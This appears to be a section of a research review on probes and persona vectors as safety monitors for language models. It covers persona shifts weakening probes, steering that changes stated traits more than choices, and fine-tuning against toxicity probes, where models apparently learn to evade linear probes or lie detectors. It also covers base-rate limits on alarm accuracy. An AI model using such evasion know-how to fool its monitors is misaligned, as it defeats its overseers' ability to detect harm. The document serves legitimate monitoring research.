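### A change of persona

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeats the extraction with the model prompted to adopt other personas, and finds that the model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona. These differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they correspond to differences in how steering changes the model's behaviour and how well probes work.

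A toy case shows two ways in which this could weaken a probe.

| Persona | Timid reply | Assertive reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Pirate | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |

A probe built on the assistant projects activations onto (1, 0) and puts its threshold at 2, halfway between 1 and 3. The pirate's timid and assertive replies project to 3 and 4, so the probe classifies both as assertive. Playing a pirate raises the first number for every reply, and a new threshold of 3.5 would correct for that. But the gap between timid and assertive replies also shrinks from 2 to 1, because the pirate's replies differ mostly in the second number. Real replies vary around these averages, so the smaller gap would cause more errors at any threshold.

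This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor. Lu and colleagues found that models are more prone to harmful behaviour when they move away from the assistant persona, so a monitor built on that persona could be least reliable when harmful behaviour is most likely.

Some internal readings seem to transfer between personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model will choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicts the choices of very different personas, even though they prefer different tasks. The study concludes that personas largely share one representation of preference.

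The two findings may be compatible. A choice between two tasks depends only on which one scores higher, so a persona that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change the choice. A trait monitor compares each reply with a fixed threshold, so the same shift would cause errors. Preferences may also be represented more consistently than traits such as assertiveness. Testing trait and preference probes on the same model and personas would help separate these explanations.

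### Generous words and generous choices

A persona vector that transfers perfectly to new conversations may still fail to predict what a model does if the vector mostly reflects how the model talks. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested this in Qwen 2.5-7B with economic games, in which a choice has a definite dollar value.

The researchers built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in the usual way, from answers to 50 moral dilemmas for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, and later rated the steered model's replies in the games. The researchers also recorded the model's choices.

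In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Steering towards altruism with a coefficient of 3 raised the average gift from $15 to $55, so the vector can change choices as well as words. In the Apology Game, the model has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. Increasing the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%. Steering may have caused part of this mismatch by disrupting the model, because replies became less coherent at high coefficients and the stated reasons sometimes didn't fit the choice.

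For forgiveness, the rating and the behaviour diverged more clearly. In the Trust Game, the model can send up to $100 to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The model was told that this partner had previously returned nothing. Steering towards forgiveness, with coefficients up to 3, raised the forgiveness rating but lowered the amount the model sent. The steered responses mentioned rebuilding confidence and proposed a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, the responses more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties and pointed out how much the model could gain by investing.

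A small payment to someone who has betrayed you could be a sensible kind of forgiveness, so the rating isn't necessarily wrong. But using it to predict how much the model would send would get the direction of the change wrong. This may be because Sun and Zhang built the vector from examples selected by how forgiving the answers sounded, and those answers didn't involve transferring money.

Prompts that encouraged generosity raised the model's projection onto the altruism vector, but prompts that encouraged selfishness gave roughly the same projections as no prompt. A monitor based on this vector would therefore also have trouble distinguishing a model told to be selfish from one behaving normally.

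In a related result, Bajwa and Poesio found that steering a model along a direction can have a large effect on what it reports about a conversation but little effect on how it behaves. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a high-stakes direction while it read low-stakes conversations, then asked it whether the stakes were high. With a coefficient of 2, steering shifted the answer by 1.34 times the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. When the steered model wrote its own replies, a judge's score for high-stakes behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 10.

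### Training a model against toxicity probes

A probe can also stop working because the model changes. The risk is greatest when developers use the probe's score to train the model, since the model may learn to produce a lower score while behaving just as badly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this in a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training.

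They had the model respond to toxic online comments, and a text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes on layer 20 activations, using 500 examples for each probe. Next, they generated five responses to each of 10,000 comments and fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation to prefer the response with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from the text classifier, a single probe or the average of ten probes.

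After training, the researchers measured the AUROC of the probes they had used, probes they had held out, and fresh probes trained on the new model's activations.

| Source of the scores | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Probes kept aside | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

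Toxicity fell from 23% in all three cases. After training against probes, newly trained probes could still detect toxicity well. Surprisingly, they did worse after training with the text classifier, even though it never used the activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe detects to learn preferences based on that probe. The evidence for this is thin, because the team trained each model once and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses.

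Direct preference optimisation also puts limited pressure on the activations, because the probe only decides which response is better. In a harder test of whether the model learns to evade the probe, the team fine-tuned it on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, training the model directly to lower that score. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. A single probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests slight evasion. A newly trained probe reached 0.973.

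Despite the high AUROC values, an alarm with a fixed threshold may stop working after training. Wehner and Fritz think training lowers the scores of toxic and harmless responses together, which leaves their ranking almost unchanged. Suppose toxic responses used to score about 0.8 and harmless ones 0.2, and they now score 0.4 and 0.1. The AUROC could be the same, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would rarely go off. A developer would have to reset the threshold after training, which requires new labelled examples.

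Retraining a probe also requires labelled examples. Toxic text is easy to label because a classifier can recognise it. If a model learned to deceive in a way that neither the probe nor the text revealed, researchers would have no reliable labels for training a new probe. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model has lost its toxic reasoning or keeps it while producing harmless text.

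Results from other kinds of training are less reassuring. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that models can learn to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes using attention or the maximum score over the tokens resist this. They also cite Cundy and Gleave (2025), who found that training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the details.

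A monitor attached to a separate model avoids part of the problem, because fine-tuning the monitored model doesn't change the monitor. Guan and colleagues used preference optimisation to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct safer, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions. Under the two jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. They then ran every answer through the 32B model and replaced an answer with a refusal whenever the rolling probe raised an alarm. This cut the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Text monitors gave similar protection in a smaller model, and the probe didn't save computation because the 32B model had to process every answer. The jailbreaks were also fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

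### When harmful prompts are rare

Test sets contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than ordinary use does, so a probe's alarms are correct more often in testing than they would be in practice. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

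In general, if b is the share of prompts that are harmful, t the share of these that the probe catches and f the share of harmless prompts it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The same probe gives very different results as harmful prompts become rarer.

| Harmful prompts | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 42 in 100, as in the whole-reply test of Guan and colleagues | 99% |
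| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are, so it doesn't show what share of alarms would be false when harm is rare. On unfinished replies, the rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. If 1 in 1,000 replies were harmful, about 5% of the alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct. With Qwen3Guard's rates, under 2% would be correct, although Qwen3Guard catches slightly more of the harmful replies. When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching the few harmful replies still missed. These figures are only illustrative, because the safe replies in that test were responses to jailbreaks, and false alarms could be more or less common in ordinary conversations.

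If 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, a probe that catches 95% of them can wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 harmless prompts for half of its alarms to be correct. A test set with a few hundred harmless examples is too small to show that a probe meets this target. A probe that met it would usually raise no false alarms on 483 harmless prompts, but so would many probes with twice the permitted false alarm rate. Developers would need tens of thousands of harmless examples, ideally from real use, and the set should include difficult cases such as quoted slurs.

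How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If every alarm blocks a reply, the probe in the example blocks about ten legitimate requests for each harmful one. A developer could instead use the probe as a first check and send only the flagged conversations to a text monitor, which takes more compute. If the text monitor also caught 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were unrelated to the probe's, it would flag about 90 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones out of the original 100,000. About 90% of the final alarms would be correct, and the text monitor would have processed only 1.1% of the traffic. In practice, the errors are likely to overlap, because a harmless conversation full of violent language can trigger both monitors.
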